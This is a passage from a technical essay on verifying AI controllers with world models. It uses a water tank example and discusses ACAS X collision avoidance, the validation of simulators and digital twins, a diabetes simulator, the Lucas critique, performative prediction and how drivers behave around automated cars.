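T ≥ 300 + b.

If the pump also takes an hour to start, the town can draw another 100 m³ in the meantime, and T has to rise by that much.

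| Gauge error | Time for the pump to start | Lowest safe T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 300 |
| 50 m³ | None | 350 |
| 50 m³ | 1 hour | 450 |

A backup that is slow or has poor information therefore leaves the AI fewer permitted actions, and in some states it may leave none. An airliner can use a diversion airport as a fallback only while it has the fuel to get there.

The tank's backup also depends on assumptions: a working pump, electricity, a gauge within its stated error, and a town that draws no more than 100 m³ an hour. Since the AI relied on nearly all of these too, the backup protects against bad decisions by the AI but not against a burst main or a broken gauge. Those items stay on the assumption list. To protect against them, the operator needs a fallback that depends on fewer or different things, such as a valve that isolates the damaged pipe, or a second pump with its own generator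 and float switch.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance suits these methods unusually well. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its successor, ACAS X, has a version for airliners (Xa) and one for unmanned aircraft (Xu). *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems. TCAS and ACAS X work mostly in the last minute before a possible collision, so they don't need to predict far ahead. Their advisories come from a short list, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet a minute or more". Aircraft move according to well-known physics. Most broadcast their altitude and many also broadcast a satellite position, though gliders and ultralights may carry no transponder.

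To build ACAS X, engineers divide the possible encounters into a grid. They work backwards from the moment of collision and calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in each state, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. The aircraft carries the results as a table, and the onboard system selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. The designers kept the grid manageable by using very few variables. The vertical version has five: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's rate of climb, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, which is the only variable used to represent horizontal motion.

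The resulting table also shows that a safe system has to act while a fallback can still work. In an example with only "climb" and "descend" available, the best choice in some states just before a collision is to issue no advisory, because neither manoeuvre can prevent the collision any more.

#### What the pilot is assumed to do

An advisory has no effect until the pilot follows it. TCAS assumes that the pilot responds after five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a constant rate. ACAS X treats the delay as random, with the same chance of a response each second. If the average delay were five seconds, that chance would be 0.2 per second, and about 11% of pilots would still not have responded after ten seconds. ACAS X also models the other aircraft's acceleration as random, with an average of zero.

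These assumptions can fail, as they did over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory and two aircraft collided. Procedures now give the advisory priority. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. A proof can show at most that an advisory is safe if the pilot follows it within a stated time. It can't guarantee safety for every possible pilot, since some pilot might ignore every advisory.

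#### What verification found

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used a theorem prover to work out the positions and speeds at which each vertical advisory is safe, assuming that the pilot complies. They compared the results with a version of ACAS X then in development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem.

Engineers tried to replace the tables, which are too big for existing aircraft computers, with small neural networks. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the developers of Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks, tried it on early ACAS Xu networks. The developers checked ten properties of the networks' advice, proving some and finding inputs that violated others. These properties concerned the networks' outputs, such as which way they tell the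 pilot to turn, and not whether two aircraft would miss each other.

Both results concern prototypes and are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the 45 early networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, to compare verification tools. For instance, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculated bounds on the probability that these networks violate one of the original properties. Yarbrough and colleagues divided one ACAS Xu network into its 39,835 flat pieces in 8 seconds, while the two rival tools took about 6 and 20 minutes.

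Christensen and colleagues checked newer networks at every point of the grid, using simplified open-source versions of the system. The networks matched the original table's advice in 99.65% of horizontal states and 97.77% of vertical ones, leaving about 810,000 vertical states where they differed. Some of those errors may be harmless, but a wrong advisory can send a pilot towards the other aircraft. The researchers therefore added a "safety net", a second table that stores the right answer wherever the network is wrong. Together, the network and safety net match the original table at every grid point. They take up 223 MiB for the vertical system, compared with at least 4 GiB for a purely table-based ACAS X.

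This check is complete, but only for the grid points, so the system has to round a real encounter to the nearest one. It also relies on the original table being correct, including the table's assumptions about pilots. The simplified systems are much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet a second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion.

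Regulators accepted ACAS Xa mainly on the evidence of simulations and flight tests. Formal analysis was a supplement, even though the domain has few actions, few variables and good measurements. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers simulated very large numbers of encounters, using models built from nine months of American radar records. They also flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in ordinary operations, which showed that it needed further changes.

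Good performance within the model is also weak evidence about encounters the system wasn't designed to handle. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., even though TCAS had performed as intended. Katz and colleagues conclude that helicopters need their own version, ACAS Xr.

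## Checking the simulator or digital twin

The developers of ACAS X could run far more encounters in simulation than in the air. Many other domains have simulators too, and some have a *digital twin*, a simulator of one particular physical system that is updated with data from that system and used to make decisions about it. The term came out of NASA planning work around 2010. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) includes nuclear reactors, farms, hospital operations and cancer tumours among the systems worth twinning.

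An existing simulator is a good sign for a domain because it shows that people have already worked out much of how the system behaves. It also provides a baseline for a new controller to beat and makes testing fast. The review *Diabetes Technology* reports that one medical simulator simulates 24 hours of automatic insulin dosing in under two seconds, so 10,000 simulated days take less than six hours. ARIA therefore asked its pilot teams to start looking for datasets or simulators. But a simulator is not yet a world model that a verifier can use.

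One reason is that a simulator usually covers only one case at a time. Given a starting volume, a pump schedule and one pattern of demand, a simulator of the 1,000 m³ tank returns one future, but the verifier has to determine what could happen under every pattern of demand between 40 and 100 m³ an hour. The simulator's equations may also be spread over thousands of lines of code, with lookup tables and special cases that nobody wrote down elsewhere. Its arithmetic is approximate, often with no known limit on the error, and people have compared its results with reality only in the conditions they happened to record.

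### Three questions about a simulator

Engineers use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to answer three separate questions about a simulator. The definitions below follow the National Academies, and the tank examples are illustrations.

| | Question | A way for the tank's simulator to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the code solve the model's equations correctly? | It takes time steps that are too long |
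| Validation | How accurately does the model represent the real world, for the intended use? | It has no leaks |
| Uncertainty quantification | How uncertain is each prediction, and where does the uncertainty come from? | It gives one number for tomorrow's volume and no range |

Only validation compares the model with the world. Verification of a simulator does not, and neither does the work of the verifier in guaranteed-safe AI, which is a different kind of verification.

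Verification can fail even when the equations are right. Suppose a tank holding 500 m³ of water drains at an hourly rate equal to half of what it holds at that moment. After an hour, 303 m³ is left. A simulator that takes one-hour steps subtracts half of 500 and gives 250 m³. With six-minute steps, it gives 299 m³. Engineers often shorten the steps until the answer stops changing, which is good evidence that the error is small, but a proof needs an upper limit on the error.

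As an example of uncertainty, suppose the pump runs for four hours, starting from a gauge reading of 400 m³. If the pump delivers 120 m³ an hour and the town draws 70, the simulator predicts 600 m³. The gauge may be wrong by 50 m³, the pump's delivery by 5 an hour and the demand by 30 an hour, so the prediction may be wrong by 50 + 20 + 120, or 190 m³. Most of that comes from demand, so a better pump model would hardly help. This figure doesn't include error from anything missing from the equations, such as a leak.

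How well engineers can answer these questions depends on the kind of model. The National Academies found that the methods for answering them are mathematically mature for some models, such as differential equations from a single discipline, but less mature for models fitted to data and for systems of many coupled parts. Most infrastructure is made up of many coupled parts. The committee also heard repeatedly that digital twins get more publicity than the evidence of their success justifies.

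Standards for checking simulators and digital twins are developing slowly. In January 2026, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach*, which advises on checking a model from its creation onwards. For digital twins in manufacturing, a ballot on starting a standard for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) opened only on 29 June 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Automation systems and integration*, part 8. The *Digital Twins Workshops Summary Report* (Frechette, Shao and Pease, 2026) lists VVUQ as a persistent challenge for manufacturers.

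### What 10,000 clean runs prove

Suppose an engineer simulates 10,000 years of the tank, each with randomly drawn demand, and the reserve never runs low. If the probability of failure in a run is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 10,000 runs, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the controller fails in no more than about 3 in 10,000 simulated years.

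This figure describes the simulator. If the simulator does not model leaks, no number of runs will reveal one. If a main bursts with a probability of 0.05 a year, as assumed earlier, and everything else in the simulator is right, then by the union bound the real tank's probability of failure is at most the simulator's figure plus 0.05.

| Clean simulated years | Bound in the simulator | Bound for the real tank |
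|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0503 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.050003 |

The last 990,000 runs improve the guarantee by only 0.0003.

The bound also assumes that the simulated years resemble future years. If the program that samples demand never produces a heatwave, the runs don't test how the controller handles one. The runs must also be ones that weren't used to tune the controller. An engineer who adjusts the pump rule until it passes 10,000 particular scenarios has shown only that it passes those, and needs to test it on new ones to get a bound.

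The same arithmetic applies to real tests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly optimistic, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. With 95% confidence, the test shows only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate holds only under the test conditions, which may change if, for example, other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them.

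### When the controller changes

A simulator's validation data usually come from a system operated by people. A new controller may put the system into states that those operators never reached.

Suppose the tank's real pump delivers nothing for the first ten minutes after each start, while the simulated pump works at once. Each start then delivers 20 m³ less than the simulator predicts. The human operators started the pump twice a day, so the simulator was wrong by 40 m³ a day, or about 2% of the roughly 1,700 m³ that the town uses. An error that small is easy to miss or to put down to the meters. A new controller that follows the price of electricity might start the pump twelve times a day, which would raise the error to 240 m³ a day, or 14%, with no change to the simulator. The controller was also likely to choose such a schedule, because frequent starts don't reduce the water delivered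 in the simulator.

Searching for a good plan makes simulator errors worse even if they are random and average to zero. Suppose every plan available to the controller would really take the tank down to 190 m³, 10 m³ below its reserve. The simulator's prediction for each plan is off by a random amount, typically 5 m³ in either direction. The controller picks the plan with the highest predicted minimum volume.

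| Plans compared | Average predicted minimum of the chosen plan | Real minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 10 | 198 | 190 |
| 100 | 203 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 209 | 190 |

Assuming the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, the chosen plan typically looks safe when 100 plans are compared, and appears to have a comfortable margin when 10,000 are. The top-ranked plan is the one whose safety the simulator overstates most. A more capable optimiser can compare more plans, so the same simulator becomes less trustworthy as the AI using it improves.

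One remedy is to subtract a margin from each predicted minimum, equal to the largest error the simulator could make on any plan. The result can never exceed the real minimum, however many plans the controller compares. A small average error doesn't guarantee this.

### The diabetes simulator

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator in place of animal trials. The case shows how useful a simulator can be and how narrow its approval should be.

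People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as a drug. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, a dangerously low glucose level. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm chooses the dose and a pump delivers it. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator to test such algorithms. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children. All the patients share the same equations, but each has different values for the 26 free parameters. The simulator also imitates the errors of three glucose sensors and the delivery of two insulin pumps.

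At its centre is a balance much like the tank's. In any short period,

change in blood glucose = glucose made by the liver + glucose absorbed from food − glucose used by the brain and red blood cells − glucose lost through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues.

This has the form of an identity, but each flow is a relation fitted to data. In 2008 there was no reliable information on how the parameters varied together among people with diabetes. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers took the pattern of variation from adults without the disease and shifted the averages.

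#### What the FDA accepted

Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, dates the FDA's acceptance of it to 18 January 2008. The decision allowed simulation to replace animal trials in the preclinical testing of dosing algorithms. On 17 April the agency approved a human trial whose only preclinical evidence came from the simulator.

Kovatchev and colleagues argue that a large simulated population covers the differences between patients better than a small animal trial can. They also say that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people, and that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials." The FDA's decision was reasonable given those limits, because the simulator only had to be a better test than animal trials, and doctors could catch problems it had missed in the clinical trial that came next.

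*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that when researchers tried automatic dosing on patients, hypoglycaemia was much more frequent than in the simulator. The simulator's developers had tested whether it could reproduce the glucose levels of adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderate hypoglycaemia. It passed, but the test did not show how often a dosing algorithm would bring patients to such levels.

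Dalla Man and colleagues traced the problem to the equation for how fast the body's tissues take up glucose under the influence of insulin:

uptake = (V₀ + V₁X) × G ÷ (K + G),

where G is the glucose in the tissues, X is the strength of insulin's action, and V₀, V₁ and K are fitted numbers. Experiments had shown that insulin's effect grows when glucose falls below a certain level, which is the opposite of what a patient needs. The old equation left this out. The 2013 version multiplies X by

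1 + r × risk,

where r is another fitted number. The "risk" is zero at the patient's normal glucose level, rises as glucose falls, and levels off at 60 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl). The developers also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

The 2014 comparison tested the new version against 24 patients, each of whom ate a dinner and a breakfast under automatic dosing and again without it. This gave 96 records, and the simulator now matched the frequency of hypoglycaemia well. Including automatic dosing was the right correction, because the simulator was meant to assess that kind of controller. But 24 patients are too few to show much about rare events, and another dosing algorithm might expose a different weakness in the simulator.

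#### What it did not accept

The FDA accepted the 2008 and 2013 versions only for simulating a single meal. A user could enter a whole day of meals, but Dalla Man and colleagues warn that the results would be unrealistic because each virtual patient's parameters stay fixed, while real patients' sensitivity to insulin changes from meal to meal. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the same meal produced an identical glucose curve in the simulator at breakfast, lunch or dinner. A 2017 version added daily variation.

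Anyone who had simulated 10,000 days with the 2013 version, which regulators had accepted, could have used correct statistics to report a failure rate below 0.0003 a day. That figure would have meant very little, because there was no evidence that the simulator was accurate for anything longer than one meal. Assessors therefore need to compare the use a simulator was approved for with the proposed use, as well as check that it was approved.

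Each virtual patient represents a plausible person rather than a particular one, so the virtual patients are also not digital twins. Balmus, Wang and colleagues (*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, 2026) know of no simulated trial that has used a full digital twin of a patient, which would be continuously updated and used to guide treatment.

#### Learned twins that ignore insulin

A newer approach is to train a neural network on one patient's records. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 patients in Manchester, then repeated it for 12 from another dataset. Patients usually take extra insulin when their glucose is already high or rising. A network trained only on such records may learn to associate insulin with high glucose, or it may ignore insulin and predict that the recent trend will continue.

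A plain network, with no built-in knowledge of physiology, had the lowest error in predicting the next glucose reading. Its typical error was 7 mg/dl for the Manchester patients and 5 mg/dl for the others. But an even simpler method, which assumes that glucose will stay at its current level, was more accurate than every network at one and two hours ahead. That method cannot represent the effect of any treatment, so choosing a twin by its forecasting error could select one that is useless for comparing treatments.

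Ibrahim and colleagues changed the insulin dose in each model and checked whether predicted glucose rose or fell. A network penalised in training whenever insulin raised its predicted glucose correctly predicted a fall with more insulin, while the same design trained without the penalty predicted a rise. A dosing algorithm that relied on the second model could give insulin to a patient whose glucose was already too low.

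They acknowledge that the test is modest. It checks only the direction of the response, not its size or timing, and nobody used these networks to dose patients. But it is easy to run and applies well beyond medicine. Before trusting a simulator with a new controller, an engineer can change each of the controller's actions in turn and check that the predictions respond as expected from known science. Twins can pass such scrutiny and be useful. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a six-month randomised trial in which using each patient's digital twin to adjust their insulin-pump settings every two weeks improved glucose control.

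### From simulator to usable model

The developers of the diabetes simulator published its equations, so nobody has to work them out from the code. The 2013 version has 18 quantities that change over time. If the range of each quantity is divided into ten cells, checking every combination at a million a second would take about 32,000 years. The usual first step is to extract a simpler model that keeps only what the specification depends on.

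For the tank, suppose the simulator represents friction in the pipes and the pump's behaviour in detail. The simple model might be

next volume = volume + 120 if the pump is on − demand + w,

where w can be anything from −W to W and stands for everything the simple model leaves out. The engineer then has to find a W that is large enough. The disagreement between the simple model and the real tank is never more than the sum of two parts:

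|real − simple| ≤ |real − simulator| + |simulator − simple|.

A computer may be able to prove a bound on how much the simulator and the simple model disagree, because both are mathematical. A bound on how much the simulator and reality disagree has to come from measurements or from a physical limit. People who already have an impressive simulator can easily prove the first bound and forget that they also need the second.

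Suppose the simple model is always within 5 m³ an hour of the simulator, and the simulator has been within 15 m³ an hour of the real tank in every hour on record. Then W is 5 + 15 = 20 m³ an hour. As with the small bursts of up to 20 m³ an hour, the pump can just keep up, and the tank's lowest level is 280 − b, where b is the gauge's largest error. If W were 30, the proof would fail.

#### How far the records support the limit

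Suppose the 15 is the largest disagreement in 1,999 recorded hours, or about 83 days. If the next hour is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the chance that its disagreement is the largest yet is at most 1 in 2,000. By the union bound, the chance of exceeding the limit during a day is at most 24 in 2,000, or 0.012. This supports a 98.8% guarantee for a day. Over a year, the same calculation gives a bound of more than 4, which supports no guarantee because a probability can't exceed 1.

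To do better, the engineer needs more records, a monitor that catches the bad hours in time, or a physical reason why the disagreement can't exceed 15. The engineer can't widen W here because the pump has no spare capacity.

#### Where the limit holds

The limit is known to hold only in conditions like those on record. If the gauge can be wrong by 20 m³, the proof allows the tank to go as low as 260 m³ and as high as 920 m³. If the operators always kept it between 350 and 850 m³, nobody has compared the simulator with the tank outside that range, and the proof relies on a limit that is untested there. The new controller may also switch the pump in ways that don't appear in the records.

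The operator could forbid the untested conditions in the specification, though this leaves the controller less freedom and may make the proof impossible. Otherwise someone has to collect the missing data. This can be done in a supervised trial, where a person watches the new controller run the tank for a few weeks and takes over if the level approaches the reserve. The patients who tried automatic dosing provided similar data for the diabetes simulator.

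#### Keeping the model and the proof in step

The real system will keep changing after the trial. The National Academies conclude that VVUQ for a digital twin must be continual, because equipment ages, sensors change and people use the twin for new purposes. The physical system may also enter states far from any the engineers considered when they first checked the code. A runtime monitor can compare each hour's prediction with what happened and trigger the fallback when the difference exceeds W.

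A digital twin updates itself, so a proof about one version does not automatically cover the next. Proving safety for a range of models avoids having to start again after every update. In the tank's case, the proof covers any combination of errors that adds up to no more than 20 m³ an hour. If new data show that the pump now delivers 110 m³ an hour instead of 120, the proof still applies as long as all other errors add up to no more than 10. If the pump delivers only 95, the shortfall of 25 exceeds the limit, and the operator needs a new pump before using the controller again.

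## Checking how much depends on people who react

The tank's model reduces a whole town to two numbers: people draw at least 40 and at most 100 m³ of water an hour. This works as long as nothing the water company does changes how much they draw. Suppose the company has to replace a stretch of main and notifies every household that the water will be off for a day. People fill baths, buckets and bottles beforehand, and demand rises to 160 m³ an hour. With the pump delivering its full 120, a tank holding 500 m³ falls to its reserve of 200 in

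(500 − 200) ÷ (160 − 120) = 7.5 hours.

If the pump is off when the rush starts, the ordinary rule leaves it off for the first hour, and the tank reaches its reserve in 4.5 hours.

All the equipment works, and nobody behaves unreasonably. In a town of 10,000 people, the extra 60 m³ an hour comes to 45 litres per person over the 7.5 hours. The company may have ten years of records in which demand never exceeded 100, but it sent no such notices in those years, so the records support that limit only for times when no notice is sent.

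### Telling the kinds of behaviour apart

| Behaviour | In the town | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable load: people vary, but not because of the controller | Thousands of people cook, wash and flush | Demand keeps its pattern when the company changes the controller |
| Adaptation: habits drift because circumstances have changed | Steady pressure leads people to install stronger showers | Demand shifts gradually after a change, even among people who never heard of it |
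| Strategic behaviour: people respond to the controller or its rules in their own interest | Households store water after a notice | The behaviour starts when people learn of the rule, and changes when the reward does |
| Adversarial behaviour: someone wants the harm itself | A vandal opens hydrants to empty the tank | Attacks come when the system is weakest |

A stable load is the easiest to model, partly because independent choices average out. If each person's hourly use typically differs from the average by as much as the average itself, the total for 10,000 independent people typically differs from its own average by about 1%. A notice removes this advantage because everyone reacts to the same message at the same time.

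People can adapt to a system without planning to. *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle* (2020) describes drivers who began to speed when they had a steering aid that helped them stay in lane, which cancelled the safety benefit the aid had at a fixed speed. When the researchers weakened the aid above the speed limit, the drivers settled at around the limit, apparently without noticing why. A runtime monitor has a fair chance of catching a slow drift like this, but strategic behaviour can start suddenly, on the day people hear of a rule.

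The company cannot tell these four cases apart from old records, because they all look the same until something changes. It would learn more by sending notices to a few randomly chosen districts and comparing them with the rest. But even a well-run trial shows only how people respond at first, and they may respond differently after a year of experience. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting, in a stream of data, that a model's own predictions are causing the data to change.

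### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem in 1976. Governments were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these equations partly describe how people responded to the old policy, so the equations can change when the policy does.

Inflation and unemployment are the best-known example. Suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

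with everything in per cent and the numbers invented. People expect 2% inflation. In years when it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A government that looks only at the record may conclude that two points of inflation buy one point of employment, and hold inflation at 4% for good. People then come to expect 4%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

More data from the same years would not have helped the government, and ten more years of meter readings without notices would not help the water company. Lucas proposed modelling what a policy does not change, such as people's aims and the technology available to them, and working out their behaviour from that. Under his critique, a fitted relation can change with policy but does not have to. An assessor therefore has to ask which policy was in force when the data was collected, and whether the new controller amounts to a different one.

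### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can have the same effect as a policy. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that they may default, the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative* and ask what happens when someone keeps refitting a model to data it has influenced.

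Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Each refit picks the parameters with the smallest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

The refits settle on a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

- ε limits how sensitive the world is to the model. When the parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε on average.
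- γ is the least curvature of the loss, or how sharply it penalises a departure from the best fit.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that number is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1.

Suppose a water company publishes a forecast of the day's peak demand, and people store water when they read a high forecast. If the company forecasts 80 m³ an hour, demand peaks at exactly 80, and each extra cubic metre an hour in the forecast raises the peak by ε m³ an hour. The company forecasts 84 on the first day, and after that it forecasts the previous day's actual peak.

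| ε | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 82 | 81 | 80.5 | 80.25 |
| 1.5 | 84 | 86 | 89 | 93.5 | 100.25 |

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that refitting can fail to settle if any one of their conditions is missing. In one of their examples, no stable model exists. The equivalent for the tank is that a forecast of shortage (1) makes people save water, so there is no shortage (0), while a forecast of no shortage makes them use water freely, which causes one. Refitting then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The best fixed forecast is one half, which is always wrong by a half.

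This theory is about accuracy, which isn't enough for a guarantee. If a forecast of 160 comes true every day, it is stable, but the tank still runs dry. Until the refits settle, the company is also supplying a real town using a wrong model each time. This is one reason to want methods that need few attempts, which *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to provide. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same response, but people who ran out of water after the last notice may well store more after the next one.

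### How drivers treat automated cars

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that drivers may grow more aggressive around automated cars, citing a survey of drivers' intentions. Studies of how drivers actually behave have produced mixed results.

Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional drove the test car on every run, but on some runs the car carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker. As it approached, the participants signalled the last moment at which they would pull out in front of it. They accepted smaller gaps when they thought it was automated. They also left a smaller gap when moving back in after overtaking it, and positive information about the car's behaviour cut that gap from 1.7 seconds to 1.3. They did not follow it more closely. Soni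 and colleagues point out that pulling out and moving back in both put the participant in front, so the other car has to keep the distance.

The effect did not appear on American motorways. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, report on drives around Maryland in 2019 in a car that sometimes carried self-driving signs. Other drivers stared longer and looked more surprised when the car carried the signs, but there was no significant difference in tailgating or in how often they cut in. Jenness and colleagues warn that this may change once such cars are familiar.

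Recordings from Waymo's automated cars support the opposite conclusion. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 when a driver cut in front of a human-driven vehicle.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
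| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The paper offers two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know will give way, which is strategic, or they may have learned, correctly, that it brakes reliably, which is adaptation. Gap sizes alone cannot distinguish between the two. The paper is also inconsistent about which car was usually faster, which matters because an opening gap is much less dangerous than a closing one.

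#### Why the studies disagree

How drivers react to automated cars depends partly on what they believe about them. *In the driver's mind* (2024) reports that experiments found smaller gaps when the researchers told participants how the automated car would behave, and no difference when they did not. Soni and colleagues' results fit this only partly, since their participants accepted smaller gaps even before hearing anything good or bad about the car. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which drivers reacted differently only if they could see that the car was automated. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) describes another in which only people who trusted the technology followed more closely. In an early British pilot by the transport laboratory TRL, most drivers knew too little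 about automated cars to treat them differently. If beliefs matter this much, a news story could change how drivers behave without any change to the cars.

Some apparent reactions are not reactions at all. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, put 63 drivers in a simulator and raised the share of automated trucks in the traffic from 20% to 80%. The time that drivers spent following at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%, as if the trucks had made them more careful. In fact they kept the same distances as before behind each type of vehicle. They were behind a truck for 48% of their following time instead of 8%, and people leave more room behind trucks. Both totals come out right if drivers kept short gaps for about 31% of their time behind other vehicles and 5% behind trucks, at every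 level of traffic:

0.92 × 31 + 0.08 × 5 ≈ 29, and 0.52 × 31 + 0.48 × 5 ≈ 19.

Similarly, *Beyond behavioural change* examined recordings from Lyft's automated cars to find out why people seem to follow such cars more closely. Differences in traffic conditions and in the leading car's steadiness and general driving style all contributed. A model based on the assumption that drivers' attitudes change around automated cars would make wrong predictions as soon as the mix of traffic or the cars' software changed.

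Together, the studies make it likely that some drivers demand more of an automated car when that car has to keep the distance. They do not show that drivers grow steadily more aggressive. Soni and colleagues saw a hint of learning, since participants who had slowed down behind the car before overtaking moved back in closer with each encounter, but the test lasted only three days.

For a guarantee, the smallest gap matters more than the median. A world model that allows for drivers cutting in at any distance down to 3 metres would cover the typical behaviour in both columns of the Waymo data, but a collision probability calculated from human traffic alone would be out of date. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra distance. This matches the shift in the median, so it restores the usual margin but doesn't cover the worst case. A longer gap may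 also tempt more drivers to cut in.

### Allowing for any behaviour within limits

Dalrymple and colleagues would use a nondeterministic model of people, partly because they think a readable and highly accurate model of a person would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

The water company could widen the assumed range of demand to 40–160 m³ an hour. Its pump would then have to deliver 160 m³ an hour, a third more than it does now, because otherwise a long enough period of high demand would drain the tank whatever the controller did. The pump rules would also have to change. If the gauge can be wrong by 100 m³, the pump would have to run whenever the reading is below 460 m³, because the tank could lose 160 m³ in an hour with the pump off. It would have to stop whenever the reading is above 780 m³, because the stronger pump could add 120 m³ in an hour of low demand.

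| Highest demand allowed for | Pump capacity | Pump must run below | Pump must stop above | Range left to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 (as now) | 400 | 820 | 420 |
| 160 | 160 | 460 | 780 | 320 |
| 240 | 240 | 540 | 700 | 160 |
| 320 | 320 | 620 | 620 | None |

Each step requires the company to buy a bigger pump and leaves an AI less room to choose when to buy electricity. Beyond 320, at some gauge readings, the company can't prove that it is safe to run the pump for the next hour or that it is safe to stop it. It can still prove a plan safe only if it sends no notice, so that demand stays in its old range. But then the company never replaces the main, even though old mains burst.

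A modeller who allows for everything people might do can quickly end up with bounds too loose to be useful. If 4,000 households in a town each ran one tap at 10 litres a minute, the town would draw 2,400 m³ an hour, unless the pipes carried less. The same problem arises on the road. Suppose an automated car needs 5 seconds to cross a junction and can see 100 metres. A car approaching at a steady 50 km/h covers 69 metres in that time, so crossing is safe when the road looks clear. If the model also allows for the other driver accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, the distance rises to 107 metres, and waiting is the only action that can be proved safe. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

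A better-chosen set may cost much less. The company could limit the *total* that people store instead of how fast they store it. Before sending the notice, it fills the tank to a reading of 800, then runs the existing pump whenever the reading is lower. The gauge is accurate to 50 m³, so the tank holds at least 750. Ordinary use can take 100 m³ during one hour with the pump off, which leaves 650, and after that the pump covers ordinary use. The reserve therefore holds as long as people store no more than 450 m³ in total, or 45 litres each, even if they all do it in the same ten minutes. The company needs no new pump, but it now depends on people staying within that limit. If all 4,000 households filled a 150-litre bath, they would exceed it by taking 600 m³.

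### Assuming aims, or removing the incentive

A *game-theoretic* model derives behaviour from what people want. In the version that Perdomo and colleagues use for loan applicants, a person with details x, facing a model θ, presents whatever details x′ maximise

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

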